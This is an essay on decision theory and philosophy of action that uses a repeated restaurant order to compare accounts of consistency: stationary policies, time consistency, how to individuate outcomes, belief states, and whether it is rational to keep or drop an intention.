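# Must a rational agent act the same way whenever the same situation recurs?

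## What does it mean to act on a consistent policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, and game theory extends it to agents whose choices affect one another. Both fields rely on the idea that a rational agent is consistent. In the simplest sense, this means that the agent does the same thing whenever it meets the same situation. The economist John Kay calls this the premise of rational choice models, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. He tests it with the example of a diner who goes to the same restaurant on Wednesday and Thursday, gets the same menu, and orders beef the first night and lamb the second. Kay doubts that anyone can settle objectively whether the two evenings were the same situation, but this section assumes for now that they were.

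Whether the diner has been inconsistent still depends on what "inconsistent" means. Sugden (1991), discussing economists who equate rationality with consistency, remarked that choices are consistent with one another only from the perspective of some theory. Several such theories are in use, and a diner can satisfy one while violating another.

### States, histories and policies

The basic terms come from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines them, and the restaurant example is enough to illustrate them.

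A *state* is the agent's or the model's description of the present situation. In the diner's case, the state is the menu. Most evenings it is the meat menu, with beef and lamb, and some evenings it is the fish menu, with lamb and fish. The *dynamics* are the laws by which the environment produces rewards and next states from actions. Here they determine how good each dinner is and which menu appears the following night. The *history* is everything the diner has observed and done so far. For example, the diner might have ordered beef from the meat menu on the first night and got a tough steak, ordered lamb from the same menu on the second night and had a good dinner, and been given the meat menu again on the third.

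A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation it may meet. Formally, the history at period *t* is *h<sub>t</sub>* = (*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*), where *s* stands for states and *a* for actions, and a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every possible history. Grand-Clément can leave rewards out of the history because the states and actions determine them in that model. For a diner who does not know beforehand what the kitchen will produce, the history must include rewards as well.

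A *stationary policy* gives the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, whenever the same state recurs. For example, a diner might always order beef from the meat menu and lamb from the fish menu. Under a *history-dependent policy*, the action in a state may depend on what happened before. The diner might order whichever dish on the meat menu they did not have last time, or order beef on Wednesdays and lamb on Thursdays, which requires keeping track of the date. An *adaptive policy* is a history-dependent policy that uses past results to change later behaviour, such as ordering beef until two steaks in a row are tough and lamb from then on. A diner who simply alternates dishes is not adapting, because the quality of the dinners does not affect the next order.

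Stationary policies are a very small subset of history-dependent ones. Suppose the meat menu appears every night for ten nights. Leaving randomisation aside, there are two stationary policies, always beef and always lamb. A history-dependent policy specifies what to order after every possible sequence of earlier orders. There are 512 such sequences by the tenth night and 1,023 across all ten nights, which makes 2<sup>1023</sup> policies. There are more if the choice can also depend on how good the food was.

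Game theorists make the same distinction but call a policy a "strategy". Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, worked with stationary strategies. According to the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a player using such a strategy plays the same way each time the game reaches a given state, however it got there. Stationary strategies are appealing partly because they are practical. Vrieze notes in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* that a player needs to remember only one decision rule for each state, whereas a strategy that depends on the entire history can be a huge task to carry out.

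The words "or the same probabilities" in the definition allow the diner to follow the same policy and still order different meals. Suppose the policy for the meat menu is to toss a coin and order beef on heads and lamb on tails. The rule is the same on Wednesday and Thursday, but the two orders will differ half the time. Grand-Clément notes that this is awkward in medicine, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A doctor following a randomised stationary policy makes a new random draw at every visit, so two patients in identical condition may leave with different prescriptions.

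So beef on Wednesday and lamb on Thursday do not prove that the diner's policy varied, and beef every night would not prove that it was stationary. A diner who would give up beef after two tough steaks, but has had only good ones, behaves just like a diner who would never give it up. An observer can't tell them apart because a policy covers every history that could have occurred, and the observer sees only one. A longer record helps (a diner who tossed a coin each night would alternate perfectly over ten nights only once in 512 tries), but it never amounts to proof.

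### Three demands under one name

Besides doing the same thing in the same state, consistency can mean having coherent preferences at a single time. Preferences are coherent, in the usual sense, if they are complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent that likes beef at least as much as lamb, and lamb at least as much as fish, likes beef at least as much as fish). Gossner and Kuzmics (2015), in *Preferences under Ignorance*, use the word "consistent" only in this sense. They start from choice rules, which specify what the agent chooses from every possible menu, and they allow rules that no coherent preference could produce.

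Suppose the restaurant's diner, when offered two dishes, always takes beef over lamb, lamb over fish, and fish over beef. The policy is stationary because the diner makes the same choice from each menu every time, but the preferences behind it are circular. If all three dishes appear on one menu, any order will conflict with one of the diner's habits. *A problem in the world or a problem in the model* (Collins, 2018) quotes a book review in which Kay gives the requirement economists have imposed since Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947): an agent that takes A when B is available never takes B when A is available. This requirement applies across different menus, so it demands much more than making the same choice whenever the same menu recurs. Circular preferences are also the classic target of the *money pump*, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for what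 it could have kept for free.

Coherent preferences can benefit even a diner who has no idea which dish is best. In Gossner and Kuzmics's model, the decision maker picks a choice rule without knowing what the options are worth, follows it through a large number of menus, learns only how well it did on average, and may then swap that average for an outside option. Suppose one of the three dishes is worth 1 to the diner, the other two are worth 0, and the three two-dish menus come up equally often. A diner who ranks beef over lamb over fish eats beef at two dinners in three, lamb at one in three and fish never, and so averages 2/3, 1/3 or 0 with equal chances. The circular diner eats each dish a third of the time and is certain to average 1/3. Both therefore expect 1/3. Now suppose they can switch at the end to another restaurant worth 1/3 a night. The ranking diner stays after averaging 2/3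 and otherwise leaves, which raises the expected value to 4/9, while the circular diner still gets 1/3.

The result holds only if the decision maker is not too averse to risk. A sufficiently risk-averse one does best to treat all dishes as equal, at least where the menus favour no dish over another. Nor does the result support keeping to a rule regardless of outcomes, since the whole gain comes from being free to drop the rule once the outcomes are known.

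*Time consistency* is a different demand. It requires an agent to carry out the plan it earlier judged best, unless it learns something unforeseen. A diner who decides on Tuesday to have beef on Wednesday and lamb on Thursday, and then does so, is time consistent without having done the same thing twice. Another diner who resolves every evening to switch to lamb from the next day, but orders beef every evening, does the same thing each time and is not time consistent, because he never carries out his plan.

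Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, states these demands as separate axioms. One requires preferences to be complete and transitive in each period. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the decision maker's rankings today to agree with the rankings they will have once they know which state occurred. Both axioms allow tastes to depend on past consumption, as when someone forms a habit or tires of a food. A decision maker can therefore satisfy both and still need the whole history to choose well, even when the evolution of the physical state does not depend on the past.

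### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The diner who is always about to switch to lamb has a well-known counterpart in the study of saving and impatience, where the terms are easy to confuse. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, considers preferences over dated payments and allows them to differ from one date to the next. Three questions show the structure of these preferences, and in each the person names the smallest later sum worth waiting for.

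- Question A, asked today: $100 now, or more in a week?
- Question B, asked today: $100 in four weeks, or more in five?
- Question C, asked four weeks from now: $100 at once, or more a week later?

| Property of preferences | What it requires | Answers that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | At any one moment, the ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and the gap between them, however far off both are | A and B |
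| Time invariance | The ranking of payments at given distances from "now" is the same whatever the date | A and C |
| Time consistency | The ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever the person considers it | B and C |

Any two of these properties imply the third. In the three questions, if A matches B and A matches C, then B matches C. Halevy proves this for all amounts and dates by chaining the definitions together in the same way. Someone who demands $110 to wait a week starting today, but only $102 to wait a week starting a month from now, lacks stationarity. If that person will be just as impatient when the month is up, time invariance holds, so time consistency fails.

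Most researchers had assumed time invariance, so they took any mismatch between A and B as a sign of time inconsistency. Halevy put the questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, with real payments and later sums from $99 to $110. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time consistent by the strictest reading, and 15 of those did not have stationary preferences. Of the 61 who were time inconsistent, 25 had given matching answers to A and B, so an experimenter who asked only on the first day would have missed them. A second run with 59 students gave similar results.

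The figures show what students chose but not why, and some of the apparent inconsistency may be a response to events. A student who runs out of cash in week four will want the money at once, which need not mean abandoning a plan. Halevy found 25 students who took every immediate payment on at least one of the relevant lists, as someone short of money might. Excluding them raises the time-consistent share from 48 to 55 per cent.

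A diner who likes variety can violate stationarity without violating time consistency, as a similar case in Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* shows. Someone likes a glass of wine now and then, had none yesterday, and expects to have one in nine days. This person may sensibly prefer wine today to no wine today, but no wine in ten days to wine in ten days. These preferences violate stationarity, but they are time consistent because on the tenth day the person will still agree that no wine is better. By the theorem, they must therefore violate time invariance, which had looked like a harmless assumption that tastes don't change. Schwarz also disputes Halevy's remark that the framework places no restriction on how different dates interact, because ranking a payment by its date alone assumes that what comes before and after it makes no difference. That objection seems right, and it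 limits what the framework can describe, but it doesn't affect the proof.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, remove much of the difficulty by defining the three properties over whole streams of consumption, with preferences that may depend on the history so far. Any two of the properties still imply the third. Under these definitions, time invariance implies that past consumption has no effect on preferences, so the variety-loving diner's preferences are not time invariant, but they can still be time consistent.

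Their main application is a case where time consistency rules out treating every date alike. Suppose two partners start with equal weight in their household's decisions, but one discounts next year's welfare by a factor of 0.9 and the other by 0.8. If the household keeps the weights equal every year, it will later reverse its own plans. To stay time consistent, it must let the more patient partner's weight grow, to about 64 per cent after five years.

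None of this determines whether a policy is stationary. Stationary *preferences* concern how an agent ranks delayed rewards at one moment, while stationary *policies* concern what an agent does when a state recurs. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationary preferences, warned in a passage Millner and Heal quote that his postulates concern "only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions. A diner with stationary preferences may try both dishes to find out which is better, and so follow an adaptive policy. The diner who always plans to switch to lamb but never does has a stationary policy and non-stationary preferences. Many writers on learning by trial and reward, including Padakandla (2020) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, also call an *environment* stationary when its dynamics do not vary over time.

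The dispute over the diner is about policies. Some decision theorists hold that an agent is inconsistent if it acts differently when the same state recurs, since whatever made the first act best is still there. Others reply that an agent does better by letting past results change how it acts if it does not know the dynamics of its environment or if the environment changes.

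## When do two occasions count as the same situation?

The charge against the diner assumes that Wednesday and Thursday were the same situation, and someone defending the diner can deny that. The obvious defence is that the diner likes variety, so lamb after a night of beef is a different and better dinner than lamb after a night of lamb. Kay calls this defence hopeless because anything people do must in some sense reflect their real preferences, or they would have done something else, so the explanation fits whatever the diner orders and explains nothing. In another column, Kay makes the same complaint about the reply that the first dinner changed the circumstances of the second, because it preserves the diner's rationality only by making the word meaningless.

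A taste for variety can be a definite hypothesis, so Kay is a little too quick here. A diner who tires of a dish for a day or two will rarely order it twice in a row, will order beef again by the weekend, and will be more likely to choose lamb after eating beef for lunch somewhere else. Five beef dinners in a row would refute the hypothesis. But it explains nothing to name a taste after each choice, calling it variety if the order changed and loyalty if it didn't.

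The complaint is strongest against economists who define preferences by choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice and is distinct from it. On that view, people can fail to choose what they prefer, so the fact that someone did something doesn't mean they preferred it.

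### Imperfect knowledge

Kay argues that people who know only part of the facts have no objective test of whether one situation repeats another. His example is Anthony Eden, who saw a close analogy between the appeasement of Hitler in 1938 and Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956, and failed to recognise how much the world had changed. Elsewhere, Kay considers a top-rated mortgage security and a US Treasury bond that sold at similar prices three years ago and sell at different prices now. Either investors have been inconsistent or the facts have changed, and traders make and lose money judging which. In the same column, he mentions farmers in Papua New Guinea who plant only half their land when they fear witchcraft. An economist can call them consistent as long as they stick to that principle, and Kay asks whether planting only when in a good mood would also count as consistent.

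In *Life After “Rational Expectations”?*, the economists Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg (2010) start from the textbook view that a rational person decides consistently in pursuing their own objectives. Economists wanted to test this without having to know what people were thinking, so they defined consistency as a set of logical conditions on choices. Frydman and Goldberg object with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who finds one apple left in the basket takes nothing, so that someone else can have it. If there are two apples, the same guest takes one. The guest could take an apple or nothing both times but chose differently, which violates the requirement that economists took from Samuelson, even though anyone who knows about table manners would see nothing wrong with the guest's choices.

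Frydman and Goldberg concede that an economist who knows the manners can explain the guest's choices as consistent by adding decency to the guest's objectives. They think consistency is much harder to judge in financial markets, where choices depend on forecasts as well as tastes. No general procedure determines how a rational person should forecast, so an observer has no standard for judging whether people are pursuing their objectives consistently.

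One of Frydman and Goldberg's examples is a forecasting rule that was common in economic models of the 1960s. Someone expects wheat to cost $5 a bushel, finds that it costs $7, and raises the forecast by half the error, to $6. If prices keep climbing faster, this person's errors keep growing. A forecaster who wanted to make a profit would notice, suspect that the market had changed, and look for another method. The rational expectations hypothesis, which replaced such rules, assumes that people forecast with the economist's own model. Frydman and Goldberg object that this too is a single strategy fixed in advance for every date. In *Beyond Mechanical Markets* (2011), they connect the objection with Karl Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate today what people will only know tomorrow. The regularities they expect to find in markets depend on context, and begin and end at times no one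 can fully predict. So a list of possible states drawn up today may lack distinctions that the agent will need later.

Kay's claim about sameness goes further than this, and it treats two questions as one. The first is whether two occasions are in fact alike in a given respect. Whether the same cook was at the stove on both nights is a fact, even if no diner knows it. Likewise, two occasions in a Markov decision process are alike if each action would bring the same rewards and the same next states with the same probabilities, whether or not the agent knows this. The second question is which differences matter, and facts about the kitchen alone can't answer it. Thursday always differs from Wednesday in some way, if only in the date and the diner's memory of the night before. Which of these differences matter depends on what the diner cares about and has reason to believe.

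### Counting the whole history as the state

Suppose the defender counts two occasions as the same situation only if their entire histories match. Let *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and let π(*a* | *h*) be the probability that a history-dependent policy π assigns to action *a* after history *h*. We can then build a second model whose states are histories. If the history so far is *h<sub>t</sub>*, ending in *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the agent takes action *a*, the next state is the longer history (*h<sub>t</sub>*, *a*, *s*′), with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *a*). Rewards are unchanged. In this model, π assigns fixed action probabilities to each state, so it is stationary.

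The agent's behaviour does not change. In both models, the probability of a given course of events is the probability of the starting state, times π(*a*<sub>0</sub> | *h*<sub>0</sub>), times *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>), times π(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub>), and so on. The agent's expected reward is therefore the same too. The construction also works if the history includes past rewards.

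If a model treats the agent's entire history as its state, no state ever recurs, because each history is longer than the one before it. Every policy is then stationary, so requiring stationarity rules nothing out.

Other descriptions fall in between. The table covers the diner who gets the meat menu ten nights in a row and, as before, leaves out randomised policies.

| What the state records | States over ten nights | Stationary policies | Who now counts as consistent |
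|---|---|---|---|
| The menu | 1 | 2 | Diners who never change their order |
| The menu and the last dish ordered | 3 | 8 | Also diners who alternate |
| The menu and the date | 10 | 1,024 | Also anyone following a fixed list of ten orders |
| All orders so far | 1,023 | 2<sup>1023</sup> | Everyone |

If the diner's policy may depend on the date, as in the third row, an observer who sees only what the diner ate can never prove inconsistency, because each of the 1,024 possible lists of ten orders fits such a policy. The last row adds only differences in what the diner would have done after other orders.

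### The triviality objection

If every policy is consistent, calling an agent consistent tells us nothing about it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reports a version of this objection that Rohin Shah raised in a debate over whether coherence arguments predict how advanced AI will behave. Shah's example is a creature that twitches on the ground. If a "situation" is the entire history of the world so far, we can define a utility function (a numerical measure of what an agent wants) that equals 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 otherwise. The creature then maximises its utility.

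Even if a situation is defined as a snapshot of the world rather than a whole history, it will not recur if the snapshots are detailed enough. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to get back to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences look circular, but the final state is not quite the same as the first, because the traveller is slightly older and has new memories and perhaps a sunburn. In practice people ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though the person now remembers the first offer. But the axioms of coherence allow an agent to treat that memory as hugely important.

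Nor can one solve the problem by banning history from the description. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world in any single year need reveal whether the author has succeeded, yet the goal is perfectly intelligible. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence behind this discussion, while standing by its broad thrust.)

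Grace answers that we should compare an agent's choices with its actual preferences, rather than test its behaviour alone. An assistant program might agree to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for evenings alone. An observer can always invent a preference for that exact series of deals. But if the program actually wants a good membership and wants to save money, and just weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, its choices conflict with its own preferences.

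This is a good reply to Shah's creature if the creature has preferences apart from its twitches. Grace allows that the arguments may not apply to something without such preferences. The reply also doesn't limit what the preferences can be. Grace accepts that an agent that really values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no obvious internal pressure to change.

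### Which differences may count

Objecting to the Tuesday preference itself requires a principle about which differences an agent may care about. John Broome proposed one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) reconstructs the argument. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that these preferences are circular. He holds that staying at home to avoid mountaineering is cowardly and staying at home instead of visiting Rome is not, so these are two different outcomes. His preferences then form a ranking, from home instead of Rome, through Rome and mountaineering, to home instead of mountaineering. If Maurice may always split outcomes like this, the requirement that preferences be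 transitive rules nothing out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adopts a similar principle: outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Applying either principle requires a view about what it is rational to care about, and the verdicts vary with that view. Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are one outcome. Gustafsson, discussing the same trip, thinks a person may reasonably care about being a coward, and so treats them as two.

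Gustafsson, however, limits how outcomes can be redescribed. Maurice may care about the rejected alternative only because it determines whether he is being a coward. If so, the proper description of the first outcome is "at home and not a coward", and that outcome could occur in other choices, including one where the alternative is mountaineering. If Maurice prefers this outcome to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to this outcome, his preferences are cyclic again, and distinguishing outcomes by the rejected alternative no longer removes the cycle.

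The diner can use the same kind of defence. It is not irrational to enjoy lamb more after a night of beef, so "lamb after beef" and "lamb after lamb" can count as different dinners. Lamb on Wednesday and lamb on Thursday cannot if only the name of the day differs, which is an odd thing to care about in a dinner. The principle therefore allows the second row of the table and rules out the third, unless the date indicates some other difference, such as a delivery of fresh fish.

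Differences too small to notice raise a further puzzle, which Gustafsson illustrates with coffee. Suppose nobody can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but one and three taste different. If cups that taste alike counted as the same outcome, one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would not be the same as three. Gustafsson replies that one lump and two do differ noticeably, because one tastes different from three and two does not. The same puzzle arises over time if a restaurant takes a few grams off its steak each week. No week's steak seems different from the last, so a diner who compares only consecutive weeks will never find a reason to act differently.

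Not everyone can accept a principle of this sort. Followers of David Hume hold that only a set of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. Broome (1993), quoted by Mamou, concluded in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". James Dreier proposed a less demanding test. Maurice is not irrational if he really cares how staying at home relates to the alternative, and this should show in a preference for home-instead-of-Rome over mountaineering, a choice nobody could ever offer him.

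Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails the test because she would take skiing over home in any case. Mamou thinks that decision theory presupposes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that judging the description requires another theory. This view protects the Humean, but it gives the diner's critic no verdict until that other theory is supplied.

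Gustafsson's principle is also less neutral than it looks. He holds that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about a plan one once adopted or an offer one can no longer take up. This view is closely tied to separability, the principle that only what an agent can still reach should bear on a choice. Defenders of resolute choice will reject Gustafsson's view, so they and he can disagree about whether two occasions are the same even when they agree on every fact.

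### What the agent believes

The diner's tastes may stay the same between Wednesday and Thursday while the diner's information changes. Ngo points out that if the state leaves out memory, an agent counts as incoherent when it goes from a place it knows is good to one it knows is bad, in order to learn something, and then goes back. So the state has to include what the agent has learned, but it need not include everything the agent remembers. The *belief state*, the agent's probabilities over the facts it cannot observe, is a much smaller summary.

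Suppose the kitchen is either good, in which case 80 per cent of its steaks are tender, or poor, in which case 40 per cent are. A tender steak is worth 1 to the diner, a tough one 0, and the lamb is always worth 0.55. The diner starts out thinking the two kinds of kitchen equally likely and considers only tonight's dinner. The steak is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average, so the diner orders beef. It is tough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the kitchen is good falls to

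(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

the expected value of a steak falls to 0.5, and on Thursday the diner orders lamb. Both orders follow one stationary policy over beliefs, which is to order beef whenever the probability of a good kitchen is above 0.375.

States can recur when they are defined by the diner's beliefs instead of the whole history. A tender steak and a tough one leave the probability at 0.4 whichever came first, and after nine steaks there are 512 possible sequences of tender and tough but only ten belief states. A diner can therefore break the rule. Suppose the diner eats lamb on Thursday, learns nothing more about the steaks, and orders beef on Friday. The diner's beliefs are the same on both days, so switching to beef departs from the policy. It would not break the rule if the state were the whole history, because Friday would then be a new state.

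The diner can ignore the rest of the history without losing anything, because two histories that lead to the same beliefs also give the same odds for every later dinner (this is a theorem for problems with hidden states in general). The diner can also ignore beliefs about facts that don't affect dinner. A diner who tires of dishes also has to remember the last dish ordered. The result is roughly the smallest description that includes everything relevant to the choice.

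This description has limits, and Frydman and Goldberg's argument concerns one of them. The calculation needs a list of possible kitchens, and a diner who discovers a possibility that was not on the list has no probability to update. The description also takes the starting beliefs as given. A diner who thinks the cook may leave at any time will hold different beliefs on Friday than on Thursday, even without tasting another steak, so the two evenings are different situations for that diner. Kay's farmers also count as consistent, so long as they plant the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs, but their consistency is no reason to believe in witchcraft. Kay was therefore right that sameness depends on who is judging, but once the beliefs and tastes are fixed, some changes of behaviour depart from the policy and others do not.

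### One rule, many choices

Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion by describing the rule an agent uses instead of redescribing the situation. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*, argue that a person who always relies on the same heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the information, can seem to change from one choice to the next. Their main example is the *priority heuristic*, for choosing between gambles with stated odds. In the domain of gains it has these steps:

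1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose a person can choose between a 5 per cent chance of 100, otherwise nothing, and 5 for sure. The minimum gains, 0 and 5, differ by less than 10, so the first step does not settle the choice. The probabilities of those minimums, 95 and 100 per cent, are also too close. The third step compares the maximum gains, 100 and 5, and the person gambles. If the choice is instead between a 95 per cent chance of 100 and 95 for sure, the minimums are 0 and 95, and the person takes the sure thing at the first step. The two options in each pair have the same average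 payoff, so an economist who assumes a single attitude to risk will see the person switch from seeking risk to avoiding it. Actual choices show this pattern. In the data Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, the typical person valued the 5 per cent chance at 14, above its average payoff of 5, and the 95 per cent chance at 78, below its average payoff of 95.

They extend the argument to families. Parents who each year divide what they have equally among the children at home may still treat their children unequally overall. Suppose three children are born three years apart, each stays for 18 years, and the parents spend one unit a year. The eldest and the youngest each have the parents to themselves for three years and receive 8.5 units. The middle child, who never has the parents to themselves, receives 7. An observer who looked only at the totals might suspect favouritism.

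The priority heuristic, unlike an invented taste, can be shown to be wrong, because its steps and thresholds are fixed beforehand and it predicts *when* a person will appear to change. Hertwig and Gigerenzer contrast this with the habit of saving utility theory by adding adjustable parameters (one well-known version has five). They also say that the heuristic needs stated probabilities, so it cannot explain choices between options whose payoffs people have learned by sampling. In those choices, the pattern of caution and risk-taking reverses.

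Their argument supports the diner less than it may seem to. The two pairs of gambles are different states on any description, and someone who follows the priority heuristic always makes the same choice from the same pair. The heuristic is therefore a stationary policy, though it violates the theory of a stable attitude to risk. Defending a diner who changes their order when the menu hasn't changed requires a rule that takes something from the past as an input.

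### A consistent rule of a higher order

The adaptive diner, who orders beef until two steaks in a row are tough and lamb from then on, follows a consistent higher-order rule. That is enough to answer anyone who infers inconsistency from the changed order alone. But it is no argument for adapting, because every policy follows some such rule once histories count as part of the situation. A diner who switched dishes whenever the waiter sneezed would be following one too. Citing a rule supports the switch only if the rule responds to things that bear on the choice, and then the support comes from the evidence about the kitchen rather than from the mere existence of a rule.

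Those who favour adapting also have a reason to reject the finest-grained description. A tough steak on Wednesday is evidence about Thursday's steak only if the two have something in common, such as a cook or a supplier. An agent that treated each evening as wholly new could learn nothing from past results, so it would have nothing to adapt to. To learn, an agent must treat the dynamics as at least partly alike across occasions on which its own beliefs differ.

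Adding more of the past to the state keeps every stationary policy stationary, but it can leave the agent with far more cases to learn about than it will ever meet. No definition of "same" settles when the possible gain in reward outweighs the added difficulty of learning. Nor does any definition settle whether the Friday diner, whose beliefs and tastes had not changed, was irrational to order beef. If the situation is defined by the diner's belief state, the order departs from the policy, but that definition gives no reason why the diner should have kept to the policy.

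## Is it irrational to change course when nothing new has been learned?

The diner who orders beef on Friday makes a mistake because, given what the diner believes about the kitchen, lamb is the better order whatever the diner ate on Thursday. To find out whether changing course is itself a fault, we need a case where either option would have been reasonable both times.

Suppose a graduate is choosing between teaching and nursing. She thinks neither is better, but they are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for teachers would not settle the matter. Philosophers call such options incomparable. In March she decides to teach. In April she reconsiders and decides to become a nurse, although she has learned nothing new and wants the same things as before. Each decision was reasonable when she made it, so any mistake would lie in the sequence of the two decisions.

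### What a decision changes

Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that the graduate's decision in March did not give her a reason to teach. If it did, people could make an unjustified act justified simply by deciding to do it. On Broome's view, an intention requires consistency, so the agent must either carry it out or deliberately repudiate it, but she can repudiate it without a reason. The graduate may therefore switch to nursing, as long as she really gives up her plan to teach. She would be at fault if she still intended to teach and just never sent off the application.

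This is a weaker requirement than time consistency, which would hold her to the March plan, but it still gives her some stability. An intention stops her from drifting between the two careers until she repudiates it, even though nothing about the careers themselves does.

Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, discusses a stricter principle that Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning, proposed in earlier work. Under this principle, it is always irrational to drop an intention at the time of action if one has been confident throughout that one's grounds adequately support it. The graduate has adequate grounds for teaching even though she also has adequate grounds for nursing, so her switch is irrational by this standard. Bratman calls this kind of switch "brute shuffling".

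### Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues against shuffling by appealing to what self-governance requires. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind, and regards the two options as incomparable throughout. He governs himself at each moment, since he always acts on something that matters to him. But Bratman thinks that governing oneself over time also requires connections between those moments. A plan made earlier leaves the agent to find the means later, and rules out options that don't fit it. The young man breaks these connections by shuffling and would have kept them by staying.

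It isn't obvious why the connections should matter so much. One answer Bratman considers is that intentions exist to settle questions. He concedes that this is not conclusive, because someone could reply that an intention settles a question only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it. A further argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When generations of builders work on a cathedral, each generation intends it to go up partly through the work of the others and fits its plans to theirs, even though later builders cannot influence earlier ones. Someone who carries out an old plan is related to their earlier self in much the same way. Bratman does not think of this as a bargain between the two selves, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond when the later one keeps or breaks it.

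The comparison describes what the graduate loses by switching, but she may not care about that loss. Bratman therefore adds that people who govern their lives over time normally want to do so. Self-governance is plausibly worth wanting, whereas wanting one's choices to match for its own sake would be mere tidiness. The desire for self-governance can help a party guest keep a resolution to have only one drink when having several seems better in the moment.

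The desire also doesn't commit anyone to every plan they have made. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone receives a large reward for intending to drink a disgusting toxin, and receives it before the time comes to drink. Bratman thinks self-governance does not favour drinking, because the person would regret it afterwards. The party guest, by contrast, would regret breaking the resolution.

Bratman's conclusion is modest, because other concerns can outweigh the desire for self-governance. Even when that desire favors one option, the options may remain incomparable, just as a small rise in teachers' pay did not settle the graduate's choice. If her larger plan was to work in public service, she has kept to it, and switching only reduces how far she governs herself over time. So the argument shows that she has given up some self-governance, which most people value, but not that she is irrational.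 It has little force against someone who doesn't value self-governance.

### Ferrero's reply

Ferrero doubts that she loses even that by switching. Suppose that since March she has rented a flat near the school and done half the reading for the course. Teaching may then be the better option, which gives her an ordinary reason to carry on. But if her decision made no difference to how the two careers compare, Ferrero sees no reason why she should care about constancy. Switching may have drawbacks, but if neither career is better once she has counted them, they don't decide the matter. Sticking with teaching because of what she has already put into it would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

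It is still usually wise to keep one's plans, and Ferrero explains this by the limits on people's time and information. They can't work everything out afresh each morning, so a remembered intention serves as a summary of earlier thinking. Under Ferrero's rule, someone who has little time to deliberate, trusts their memory of an intention, and believes the intention is still warranted should keep it, unless they have acquired another intention that they consider equally well supported. The graduate falls under that exception, so she doesn't break the rule. The rule also holds at a single time, because it concerns only what she remembers and believes now, and it wouldn't apply if she had forgotten her decision to teach.

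Ferrero grants that someone who habitually shuffles between options will waste time and effort, and may eventually lose control of the course of their life. Several switches can leave a person worse off than sticking with either option would have, which is one reason some philosophers defend resolute choice. Ferrero thinks these harms support a general policy of sticking to decisions, with some exceptions. But Bratman wanted a norm that applies to each individual case, and the harms of habitual shuffling can't justify one. Ferrero has the stronger argument about the graduate, who switches only once.

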